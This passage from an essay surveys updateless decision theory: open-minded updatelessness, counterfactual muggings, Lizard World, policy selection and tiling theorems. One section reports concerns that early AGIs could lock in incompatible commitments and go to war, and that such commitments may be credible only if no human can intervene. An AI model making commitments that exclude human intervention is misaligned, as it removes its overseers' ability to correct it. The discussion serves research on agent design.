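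The alternative is open-minded updatelessness. Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the policy that is best under this revised prior, among those that fit what she has done so far. She swerves if she decides that crazy predictors should have had a probability of 50%, but if she decides on 5%, she dares, just as she would if she were closed-minded. Either way, she revises which possibilities her prior covers and the initial probabilities it gives them, but she does not conditionalize on what she has observed, including the dare itself.

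### How a predictor can exploit an open mind

A normal predictor can foresee all of this. Suppose it knows that if Alice ever thinks of crazy predictors, she will give them a prior probability above 1/10. If the predictor swerves, Alice never thinks of them and dares, but if it dares, she thinks of them and swerves. So the predictor dares, and Alice gets −1, whereas she would have gotten 0 against the same predictor if she had been closed-minded.

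Macé and colleagues define two criteria. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it has the highest expected value under the revised prior. An agent is *unexploitable* if no opponent can profit by making it aware of something that leads it to do worse against that opponent. When p is above 1/10, the only ex ante optimal policy is to swerve when dared, but Alice is unexploitable only if she dares, so she can't meet both criteria. When p is below 1/10, daring meets both, and she has no reason to change her plan.

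Open-minded updatelessness has a version for each criterion. Under the first, the agent always follows the ex ante optimal policy. Under the second, it does the same unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, the second version has Alice always dare, even if she now thinks half of all predictors are crazy.

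Macé and colleagues prefer the first version, because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. The arithmetic supports them, provided that the revised prior is a good one. Compared with always daring, a willingness to swerve costs Alice 1 against a normal predictor and saves her 9 against a crazy one. Its net value is

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1,

which is positive exactly when p is above 1/10. The point she loses to each normal predictor is like an insurance premium, and at p = 50% the insurance is worth 4 points more than it costs. If Alice accepts her revised prior and wants the policy that is best under it, she has to accept that normal predictors will sometimes take advantage of her.

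One commenter objected that this misunderstands Chicken, in which being able to revoke a commitment is a weakness. The commenter argued that Alice should estimate how many of her opponents are crazy, decide whether to commit, and then stick to her decision. But she can make that estimate only if she has thought of crazy opponents, and the problem is what she should do when she hasn't.

### The pressure to commit early

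An agent that thinks longer before committing to anything may overlook fewer possibilities, but it may also lose a commitment race. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares winning such a race to being the first driver in Chicken to throw out the steering wheel. Who counts as first depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that predicts others well may "see" a commitment before anyone has made it.

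Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. An early AGI might hurriedly adopt an updateless policy before it had thought of the ideas of fairness that others would bring to a negotiation. Kokotajlo imagines two such systems that each resolve to punish anyone who asks for more than a fair share. Their definitions of "fair" differ slightly, and when they meet years later they go to war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about commitments by AI agents. Such commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control, and incompatible commitments could lead to a race or a conflict. An open-minded AGI could at least reconsider a commitment it had made before thinking of something important.

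Kokotajlo doubted that this would end the race. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, he pointed out that agents can influence one another's revised priors. Someone who knows that an agent is open-minded can threaten it in a way it had never imagined. The agent becomes aware of the possibility, revises its prior to include people who make such threats, and gives in. Agents would still race to make commitments of this kind.

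One reply is that a fully aware agent with the same prior would have given in too. In the Chicken example, an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start and assigned them a 50% probability would also swerve, and normal predictors would also take advantage of her. On this view, open-mindedness only gives others an incentive to show an agent things it would have wanted to know at the outset. This is a good reply to the charge that awareness growth creates a new weakness, but it doesn't remove the old one, and it depends on the agent setting its revised prior well.

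### What should the revised prior be?

The definition of open-minded updatelessness leaves open how an agent should assign a prior to possibilities it becomes aware of later. Macé and colleagues would like the agent to have principles for doing this with any set of possibilities it might discover. For example, Alice might consider what evolutionary processes could have shaped her opponents, and how often these would produce a preference for crashing.

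The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. When an agent conditionalizes, it removes some possibilities and keeps the ratios between the credences of those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism requires it to keep the ratios when it adds possibilities too. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule, if π₀ and π₁ are the agent's credences before and after its awareness grows, then

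π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for all events E and F that it was already aware of. Suppose the person who has just acquired the concept of a leftist gives Jan a 1/4 chance of being one. The credences in liberal, centrist and conservative must then shrink to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16, which keeps them in the proportions 3 : 2 : 7.

However, the rule doesn't determine the 1/4. Before her awareness grew, Alice thought that every predictor was normal. Her old prior included only one kind of predictor, so there is no ratio between kinds to preserve. She could give crazy predictors a probability of 1% or 99% without breaking the rule, so she can't use it to decide whether to swerve.

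The rule can also give the wrong answer where it does apply. Pettigrew recounts a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you also give a credence of 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realize there may be another tenant. "It's Bob" and "it's a tenant" had equal credences, so if you keep their ratio, they must still be equal. That leaves no credence for the singer being the other tenant.

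Pettigrew's own counterexample applies to a version of the rule that avoids this problem. Someone knows nothing that favours Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, so they give each a credence of 1/3. They then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. They might reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of 1/4, which makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, rather than equally likely. They justify this by saying that they would have set their priors this way if they had known of all four positions from the start, which is also how an open-minded agent reasons.

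The same example shows how much the result depends on which possibilities an agent happens to distinguish. Suppose Alice sets her priors by treating every kind of predictor she can think of as equally likely. With one normal kind and one crazy kind, p is 1/2 and she swerves. With nineteen normal kinds and one crazy kind, p is 1/20 and she dares.

This weakens the authors' reply to Kokotajlo. A normal predictor has a reason to make Alice think of the crazy type, but no reason to make her think of the other eighteen normal types. Under the prior she would have if she were aware of everything, daring (−0.5) is better than swerving (−1). Becoming aware of only some possibilities can therefore leave her worse off by her own fully aware standards, and her opponent gets to choose which ones she becomes aware of. Economists study related problems of disclosure. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure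 under Unawareness* (2025), for instance, models a party that can make another aware of types the other had not conceived of. The other party must then give at least some of those types a positive probability.

*Unforeseen Evidence* argues that the mere existence of a concept may also be evidence about possibilities the agent already knew about, and it allows the agent to conditionalize as well as add new possibilities. Pettigrew applies six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. They support different rules, from one that permits any new credences to one he finds implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence.

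### Updating by another name

This freedom makes it easy to let evidence influence the revised prior. Alice thought of crazy predictors only because one dared her. If she gives them a high prior probability because of that dare, she has updated on it.

Statisticians face the same temptation when they think of a hypothesis after seeing the data. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) examines Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism", which gave open-minded updatelessness its name. In one version, an agent that thinks of a new hypothesis gives it a prior retroactively and then updates on the evidence so far. Critics object that this counts the evidence twice, because the agent may have used that evidence to come up with the hypothesis and choose its prior.

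Even a small retroactive prior can give too much weight to a hypothesis devised to fit past evidence. Suppose someone is sure that a coin is fair, watches ten tosses, and then imagines that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence. A fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, while the rigged coin was certain to. If rigging gets a retroactive prior of 1 in 1,025, the two hypotheses end up equally likely. De Heide points out that, unless the new hypothesis is inconsistent with the evidence, the agent can reach any current credence by choosing a suitable prior. An agent that keeps accepting new hypotheses that fit the past too closely may never settle on the true one, even after thinking of it.

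An open-minded updateless agent skips the final step of updating, but it can still choose a prior to suit what it has seen. Suppose the agent in the mugging sees heads and then decides, on reflection, that its prior for heads should have been 95%. That is above the threshold of 10/11, so it may keep its $100. In a comment on a later post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the authors explained that they had meant to allow revisions prompted either by new possibilities or by philosophical reflection on how to set priors. The agent could say that its revision came from such reflection. To tell whether it has cheated, we would have to know whether it would have reached the same view if the coin had landed tails.

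This requires distinguishing evidence about the world from improvements in how one thinks about it. Kokotajlo questioned whether the two are distinct. The commitment race might also continue through improvements in thinking, since agents can still influence which possibilities occur to others.

### Does the later self rewrite the earlier one?

Open-minded updatelessness doesn't reconcile the two selves in the original mugging, because the agent knew all the possibilities beforehand, so its awareness doesn't grow. The agent pays, and its later self still expects to lose $100 by doing so.

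In Chicken, revising the prior can make the two selves agree. If Alice's revised prior puts p at 50%, her revised earlier self wants her to swerve, and so does her later self, who has just seen the predictor dare. But if the revised prior puts p at 5%, the two selves disagree again. The revised earlier self wants her to dare, while the later self would much rather swerve than crash.

Even where the later self agrees with an earlier self, it agrees with one that never existed. The actual earlier self thought always daring was the best policy and was certain it would work. The later self has replaced it with a better-informed version and supplied that version's opinions. The authors describe this as deference by an agent that knows its awareness is limited to a version of itself that is aware of more. People sometimes defer in this way. Someone who leaves instructions for a house-sitter would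 usually want the sitter to depart from them if the house caught fire, even if the instructions don't mention fires.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) summarises a principle, proposed by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that makes this idea more precise. Under this principle, an agent's current credence should equal the credence it expects to have after any growth in awareness that it anticipates. If Alice expects that further thought will make her less confident that daring works, she should be less confident already. The principle is the counterpart of reflection, and it gives the earlier self a reason to trust the later self's judgement about what the earlier self had missed.

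The earlier self could also limit how much probability the later self gives to a new possibility. Suppose Alice's original prior assigns 5% to a "catch-all", the possibility that the truth is something she hasn't thought of. Any probability she later assigns to crazy predictors must come out of that 5%, so p can't exceed 1/20, and she dares. With a catch-all of 50%, she could dare or not. The limit works only if the catch-all has a definite value, as de Heide notes in discussing a version of open-minded Bayesianism that uses a catch-all.

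Most writers on the subject reject catch-alls because they see no principled way to decide how likely it is that one has overlooked something. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this is no reason to do without them. On her view, awareness growth consists in drawing finer distinctions among possibilities that the agent's credences already covered. If she is right, the earlier self had a credence in a broader possibility that included crazy predictors, though it couldn't have said what to do about them in particular. *Open-minded updatelessness* agrees that Alice should have a catch-all and that it could prevent some bad commitments, but adds that she would still need to decide what to do when a specific possibility occurred to her.

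Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) defends revising the prior on different grounds. Suppose we wanted to build an updateless AI that used humanity's own prior, had narrowed this down to two candidates, and knew that acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic. We would want the AI to find out which was right, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to use. An imaginary critic in the essay replies that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski answers that an agent can trust someone else's beliefs, or its own future beliefs, without yet knowing what they are. This supports letting the later self correct the earlier one, but only on questions where the earlier self had reason to expect the later self to know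 better.

### Has the trade-off gone away?

Soto, who discussed the proposal with its authors, thinks it leaves the trade-off between learning and commitment in place. Soto sees it as a study of which partial commitments look good from the standpoint of our current knowledge of game theory, which is itself a prior. An agent that revises its policy when it thinks of something new lets its acts depend on what others can make it think of, and it might do better if its acts depended on less.

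A commenter replied that if the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, it can take them into account, and closing its mind may then be the right choice under open-minded updatelessness. If it knows of no such reasons, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. Macé and colleagues also expect that an agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because others can predict a fixed policy more easily and will therefore take the agent's commitments more seriously.

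An agent may instead know that it is missing something without knowing what it is, and *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models such agents. Suppose that, before the game, Alice foresees that a dare would make her think of some reason to swerve, but she can't tell what it would be. Judging only by the possibilities she can describe, she expects 0 if she closes her mind now and −1 if she leaves it open, so she should close it. To prefer an open mind, she must think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that the unknown reason describes an opponent like the crazy predictor. The probability she assigns to this comes from her earlier self's prior, and if it were 5%, she would close her mind before learning what she was missing.

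## Can an agent keep learning and still honour its early judgement?

Even an agent that has thought of every possibility in advance may wonder how long its first beliefs should govern its actions. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises this question with an endless mugging.

### The same coin every week

The predictor tosses one fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week, forever. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 in each week when the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. The coin lands heads and the agent pays. A week later the predictor comes back, explains that the same toss still counts, and asks again.

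Before the toss, each weekly payment is worth $4,950, as in Nesov's original mugging. Demski assumes that a dollar always has the same value, except that later weeks are discounted to keep the total finite. The calculation for week 100 then differs from the one for week 1 only in the discount, so an agent that follows UDT and pays once pays forever. If each week counts for 1% less than the one before, always paying is worth $495,000 before the toss and −$10,000 after the coin lands heads.

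By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world it has known for almost two years isn't real. Demski expects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by then. Because the coin is tossed only once, the self that sees heads never receives anything. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would collect $10,000 about half the time, and its later selves would soon be glad of the policy.

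Repeating the mugging makes it more vivid but doesn't change its logic. One commenter compared the repeated version to a single mugging with a recurring payment, and another saw nothing wrong with paying forever. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition.

He also sketched how a bargain between the agent's interests after heads and after tails could end the payments. Suppose the agent starts with $500, the predictor visits five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases. Paying twice leaves $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million, slightly more than the 6.1 million from paying three times. This assumes that the fallback is $0 in both cases. If the fallback is instead the result of refusing to pay, as in Geometric UDT, the bargain is never to pay.

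### Lizard World

Demski's more persuasive example is about how an agent could know which decision problem it is in. The claim that UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging assumes a prior that contains the mugging and nothing that interferes with it. A realistic agent would have started with a much broader prior, because an agent can't learn something it ruled out at the start.

Suppose an agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to living on Earth, where it will face the ordinary mugging with an ex ante value of $450, and 1/2 to living on Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They will give the agent a reward R if its policy, including what it would do on Earth, is the one an updateful theory recommends.

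- Paying on Earth is worth 0.5 × $450 = $225.
- Refusing on Earth is worth 0.5 × R.

The agent refuses if R is more than $450. It does so even if it has lived on Earth for years and is certain that there are no lizards, because UDT never changes the weights of the worlds. If the prior probability of Lizard World were 1 in 1,000, the agent would refuse if R were more than $449,550.

In this case the later self is happy to refuse anyway. But lizards could also reward an agent for burning its money on Earth, and UDT would burn it if the reward were large enough. A broad prior contains many such worlds. Demski worries that an updateless agent would spend its life obeying arbitrary commands from imaginary creatures.

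A commenter replied that updateful agents have the same problem. Such an agent might start out convinced that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed, but thought that updateful agents have better remedies. If the evidence is a thousand times more likely without such a God, the agent's odds that this God exists fall by a factor of a thousand. Designers can also correct the agent's expectations directly, or use a prior that penalises complicated hypotheses. An updateless agent doesn't give Lizard World less weight after seeing evidence against it, and a preference for simplicity won't reliably exclude it. Demski's reply holds for the many false beliefs that experience would ordinarily correct, but it is weaker against the commenter's example, because a God who leaves no trace before death produces no evidence.

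### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two conditions that an agent might meet to escape the lizards. Let P₀ be its prior and Pₙ the credences it would have after updating on its first n observations.

*Eventual Learning* requires the agent to follow, at each time t, the policy that is best under P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent always uses somewhat less evidence than it has, but it eventually takes every observation into account.

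*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best under Pₙ. The agent's decisions must therefore eventually be best under its original prior, P₀, and also under each later set of credences.

An agent can adopt Eventual Learning in any environment, and the function f sets the delay. If f(t) = t, there is no delay and the agent is fully updateful. Suppose an agent makes one observation a week and sees the predictor's coin in week 10. If f(t) is half of t, rounded down, the agent pays from week 10 through week 19 and loses $1,000 before stopping in week 20. If f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, rounded down, it pays through week 1,023 and loses $101,400.

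If there is a fresh coin each week, the same agent never stops paying. In week 20 it uses its credences from week 10, which reflect what it had learned by then about predictors and coins but not how this week's coin landed. Demski wants a slow learning rate for this reason. The delay still lets the agent correct early mistakes, because Lizard World loses its weight once f(t) reaches the observations that count against it. Under Eventual Learning, then, the agent keeps commitments about recent facts and discards early mistakes, but it also gives up commitments about old facts, however good they were.

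Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy. In the weekly mugging on one coin, paying every week is best according to P₀ and never paying is best according to P₁₀, so no agent can eventually do both. The condition can hold only where the earlier and later selves eventually recommend the same actions. It therefore restricts the prior and the environment, whereas Eventual Learning is a rule for acting. Demski notes that an agent that follows UDT and satisfies Eventual Learning also satisfies Learning-UDT.

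He leaves open which broad priors would let ordinary UDT meet these conditions, and credits Diffractor with some progress on the question.

### The incentive to switch learning off

The imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that eventual updating brings back dynamic inconsistency. Before the toss, the agent can foresee that it will stop after ten payments. With the 1% weekly discount, counted from the first visit, a commitment to make the remaining payments would be worth about $447,700 to it at that point. It would pay almost that much for a device that stopped it from ever updating on the coin.

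The critic also rejects keeping UDT with a prior that limits how much one course of events can depend on another. Nothing in reality seems to impose such a limit, so recommending that prior means recommending a delusion.

Demski concedes, at least for now, that reality doesn't forbid endless muggings or Lizard Worlds. He compares the limit to an assumption that researchers make when they study learning. Exploring an unfamiliar environment may be irrational if it could contain fatal traps, so they assume there are none. He also suspects that a bounded agent can believe in only finitely many connections between branches at a time, which might supply the limit without any delusion.

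His main reply is that the incentive to stay updateless is only as good as the prior behind it. An agent with a broad, ignorant prior would bind itself to a lot of nonsense, and a rational agent can see this as well as we can. This answers the critic in Lizard World, where the agent later discovers that its prior was badly wrong, but not in the weekly mugging, where the agent learns only that the coin landed heads, not that it was unfair. A much better-informed adviser who hadn't seen how the coin landed would still have told the agent to sign up for every payment. Under Eventual Learning, the agent in the weekly mugging follows its earlier self's judgement for a while and then switches to its later self's.

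### When the coin is a digit of pi

The predictor could use a digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would value paying the same as before. One reader of Demski's essay would pay every week if the predictor used a coin but never if it used a digit, because a world with a different digit would contradict everything else. But the agent doesn't know which of the two worlds is contradictory until it has done the calculation, and by then its earlier self has already judged the policy.

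Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why logical uncertainty is harder for UDT than uncertainty about coin flips. The usual models assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Its earliest self therefore reasons as well as any later self, and can work out a complete policy for later selves to look up. But a real agent learns mathematics over time. Its earlier self can't list everything a later self might come to understand, or find the best response to each possibility, so it can only choose a program that will work out the responses later.

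Garrabrant calls this a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent has to direct a more powerful one, as people do when they build a capable AI. An agent that is updateless about coin flips hands control to a simple policy it understands, but one that is updateless about logic hands control to a reasoner it doesn't understand and somehow has to ensure that this reasoner keeps serving its original purpose.

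The earlier self may also be a bad judge. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski imagines a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use before it commits. Suppose the number was picked at random and has about 100 digits. If it is composite, the predictor asks for $100. If it is prime, the predictor pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the number been composite. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 11.

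| What the agent knows when it chooses | Chance of a prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of digits | 0.4% | −$95 |
| No prime factor below 1,000 | 5.3% | −$41 |
| No prime factor below 1,000,000 | 10.7% | +$18 |
| A full test shows it is composite | 0% | −$100 |

The agent refuses if it thinks very little, pays if it thinks somewhat longer, and refuses again if it thinks longer still. With a coin, the obvious moment to choose the policy is just before the toss. But the number was always composite, so no earlier moment, when the agent knew less, stands out as the right one.

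A commenter suggested basing the odds on how the predictor chose its statement. If the predictor's method is equally likely to produce true and false statements, the agent could pay even when it can see that the statement is false, since that policy does well on average. If the predictor searches for false statements, the agent should refuse, even if it can't tell that this one is false. Demski first objected that UDT is supposed to use the agent's own prior, and that an agent shouldn't pay for the sake of a world it always thought absurd just because the predictor took that world seriously. He later accepted that the predictor's method matters. But to take the method into account, the agent needs beliefs about predictors, and these also change as it thinks.

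Another commenter built a small model in which the agent can find only short proofs, the predictor can find medium-length ones, and settling the logical coin takes a long proof. The agent adds up what each act provably earns across the two possible results and picks the act with the highest total. It finds a short proof that paying earns $10,000 − $100 = $9,900, so it pays. But it can't work out what refusing would earn, because it can't rule out a medium-length proof that settles the coin, in which case this predictor would reward everyone. So the agent does what the earlier self would want, but only because it can't evaluate the alternative. Demski replied that an agent that assigned probabilities could guess from experience that certain calculations are hard.

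### Letting a short computation choose the policy

One way to assign such probabilities is a logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016. It works like a betting market in mathematical statements. Its prices serve as probabilities, and they improve as it runs, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor in two stages:

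1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. Use its probabilities at that point to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as its input and gives an act as its output.
3. Run the inductor for n steps, give the results to the program, and perform the act.

Suppose it takes a million steps to calculate the digit of pi, and an agent with n steps gives its early stage f(n) = √n of them. An agent with ten billion steps gives its early stage 100,000. At that stage the digit is still as uncertain as a coin toss, so the agent chooses a policy of paying, and it still pays after calculating the digit. The same policy can include giving the calculated digit to a quiz show host. An agent with a trillion steps gives its early stage a million, which is enough to calculate the digit, so it refuses to pay.

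The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, much as Nesov described. If the predictor can predict what the early stage will do, the early stage does best by choosing a policy of taking only one box. The later stage then carries out that policy, even though it can see what the predictor did.

In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent with an arbitrary goal but switches it on only if they can tell from its code that it will plant flowers. Planting flowers hinders the agent's goal, but less than never existing would. An agent that uses policy selection plants the flowers if its early stage doesn't yet know that the agent exists. If the early stage already has sense data, or axioms about itself, it can infer that someone has switched it on, and may then see no reason to plant flowers.

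The agent's behaviour therefore depends on f. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more muggings, but a cruder reasoner chooses its policies. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because an agent that accepts muggings on easier calculations has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection a "dirty hack" and offers no principle for choosing f. Another commenter warned that an agent that is too updateless may give influence to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

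Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that an even earlier stage, run for f(f(n)) steps, could decide how to use the stage after it. Demski had considered such hierarchies in *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier sketch of the method, and found that they leave open the question of "what's the earliest stage which we are OK giving power".

Some failures don't depend on f. Agents of this type occasionally take random actions in order to learn. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, but crossing for any other reason is safe. According to a proof sketch by Demski, the agent eventually finds an argument that convinces it never to cross except as an experiment. If f grows more slowly, the agent just takes longer to find the argument.

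Policy selection also locks the agent into whatever the early stage chose. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. Soto proposed a version called "slow-learning policy selection", which he thought better described what real agents do. The small reasoner that picks the policies also learns, though much more slowly than the large one that carries them out. It might recommend paying the predictor for a long time and then stop. This resembles Eventual Learning, with calculations in place of observations, and it also resolves the conflict only temporarily. Over time the agent loses its bad early beliefs, but also its willingness to pay the predictor over a digit it calculated long ago.

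### Gains that don't depend on the odds

Some of the benefits of updatelessness don't require the agent to settle on a prior. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls Agent Simulates Predictor an "all-upside" case and the mugging, where one possible self pays for another's gain, a "mixed-upside" case. The plan in an all-upside case stays good however the agent's probabilities shift as it thinks, so the agent only needs to recognise the better strategy. But in a mixed-upside case, such a shift can turn a good deal into a bad one, as it did with the large number.

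Demski suggests that all-upside cases may need a different mechanism, with firmer guarantees, from the rest. Some theories already secure only the all-upside gains, but he doubts that any natural proposal would secure only the other gains. Splitting the problem this way would settle many cases but leave the mugging in dispute.

One commenter thought an agent couldn't stop at the all-upside cases. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility would accept an offer today to become one that pays in tomorrow's mugging, so an AI whose theory rejects such payments would soon replace that theory. Demski answered that full updatelessness might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case we would have to settle for an agent that doesn't fully endorse itself.

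### Would an updateless agent keep its own decision theory?

A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* calls tiling a rather severe requirement that rules out many decision theories that might otherwise look good. Causal decision theory fails it, since an agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather become one that takes a single box. People had long assumed that UDT passes, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem proving it.

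Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved several results in *Understanding Trust*. In their model, some of the agent's acts are self-modifications, which force it to respond to other observations in a particular way. Each self-modification has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might pretend to take a soldering iron to its own circuits.

Their simplest theorem covers UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it came to behave that way. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good policy in which the agent behaves as its modified self would, without modifying itself. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

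Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines everything and no self has to trust another. They want a theorem that respects what they call the Vingean Principle, under which the earlier self may be unable to predict the later self's actions and has to trust it on general grounds.

They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, which chooses each response separately and so can fail to coordinate its responses. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions that it can tell apart, and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability q, red is worth $5q and green is worth $10(1 − q). It will press red if q is above 2/3, and would then gain by becoming a UDT 1.1 agent. One of the theorems assumes that such failures don't happen, and they acknowledge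 that the result depends almost entirely on this assumption.

The most informative theorem has five assumptions. One, Limited Self-Modification, is that each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications. The other four support the steps of the proof:

1. Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as imitating the modification when the later self already does what the modification would have forced (Fine-Grained Fairness).
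2. This is worth no more than the best pair of acts, one for now and one for later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well by taking its best act now and leaving the later act to whatever maximises the pair's value, even if it doesn't know which act that is (Faith in Joint Argmax).
4. The act that is best for the later self taken alone is also the one that fits the best pair (Action Coordination), and the agent knows that its later self will choose by UDT 1.0 (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).

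Leaving the later self alone is therefore at least as good as modifying it. A variant of the theorem uses a simpler form of trust in the later maximisation, but it requires the agent to be certain that learning its response to one observation would never change its best response to another.

The third step is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

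The first step is also open to doubt. In the comments on Demski's 2024 essay, someone argued that UDT probably doesn't tile, because decisions made at different times may be correlated with different things. A person who programs an AI to do something decides much as other people do, but the AI that does it a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power, may decide much as other advanced AIs do. If so, the programmer could expect different consequences from programming the act in advance than from leaving the decision to the AI. Fine-Grained Fairness rules this out by assumption. Demski accepted that tiling needs some such assumption and didn't think this damaged the spirit of UDT. The commenter thought a demonstration that the assumption typically holds would be very interesting.

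All these theorems use a single prior throughout. They show that an agent which always judges by that prior has no wish to change how it chooses, but not whether the prior is any good. Under the same assumptions, an agent that burns its money to please imaginary lizards would also be content to continue. The theorems don't cover an agent that follows Eventual Learning, because its later self judges by different probabilities.

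### Treating calculations as evidence

Demski and colleagues would like an updateless agent to act as though it had updated whenever that does no harm. Their example is a counterfactual mugging for $10, with a reward of $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses.

If all ten practice tosses land heads, the chance of heads on the real toss is 11/12. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these ten heads, paying is worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, or about −$0.83, so a UDT agent refuses. But the predictor may instead give the reward on tails with a probability that averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice. Paying after ten heads then also raises the expected reward in the other cases. Per unit of prior probability of seeing ten heads, paying gains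 0.5 × $100 = $50 and costs 11/12 × $10, or about $9.17, so the agent pays. As with the auxiliary bit in *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the agent should update only on what the predictor holds fixed.

If calculations worked the same way, the agent could benefit from nearly everything it works out and ignore only the results that a predictor ignores. A bad early prior would then matter much less. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to achieve this. An agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs in ways that no list of observed facts captures, so they treat its whole state of belief as the observation. But at any time, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many statements, and a statement describing all those prices is longer than any statement it has priced, so the agent would need sensible beliefs about statements too long for it to have priced. Demski and colleagues sketch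 a repair by Sam Eisenstat that reinterprets the inductor's price changes as ordinary Bayesian updates, and they conjecture that with some further conditions this would support a tiling theorem.

Demski was still deciding which theorem to attempt next when he wrote *Coherent Care* (2026). He mentions there that an agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, so that the prior could also change as the agent's understanding grew. This would be a form of open-minded updatelessness, and would need its own account of when changing the prior is justified.

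*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up that takes a different route, weakens the assumption about chess-like foresight. The agent may misjudge, by some amount ε, how well its later self will choose. The proof shows that this error isn't magnified: if the other assumptions hold exactly, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. For an agent that keeps learning from the rewards it receives, the average error over all rounds so far shrinks towards zero, although the agent may still make occasional mistakes.

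The main version of this result assumes that what the agent does after one observation is statistically independent of what it does after another. According to the paper, this assumption can be dropped if the agent either settles for a policy that may not be the best overall or accepts an obligation to explore. In either case, the agent has to see the rewards it is learning about. It can do so if the predictor tosses a fresh coin each week, since it will sometimes see tails and collect. If every weekly mugging depends on a single toss, an agent that sees heads never observes what its payments would have earned, so it can't learn from experience whether its earlier self was right to promise them.

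## Do the two selves have to agree?

The proposals so far either bring the two selves closer to agreement or decide how long the agent should follow one of them. One could argue instead that the disagreement doesn't need to be resolved, or that the two selves are answering different questions. The transparent Newcomb problem is a good test of these replies because, unlike in the mugging, following the earlier self usually makes the agent richer.

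### A million dollars in plain view

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in a small box and $1 million in a large one. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one after seeing the large one full.

Agents who would leave the $1,000 receive $990,010 on average, while those who would take it receive $11,000, so the earlier self wants to leave it. The later self can see the million and knows that nothing it does now can empty the large box, so it wants to take both.

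An agent that pays in the mugging is in the losing branch, whereas an agent that leaves the $1,000 here usually sees $1 million that the predictor would otherwise have withheld.

### Rationality at a moment

Suppose a physicist called Frank believes one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything in between. Suppose also that a dozen physicists at a conference each believe a different interpretation. Most people would call Frank irrational but see nothing wrong with the conference. They might conclude that we have to be consistent with our earlier selves but not with our colleagues.

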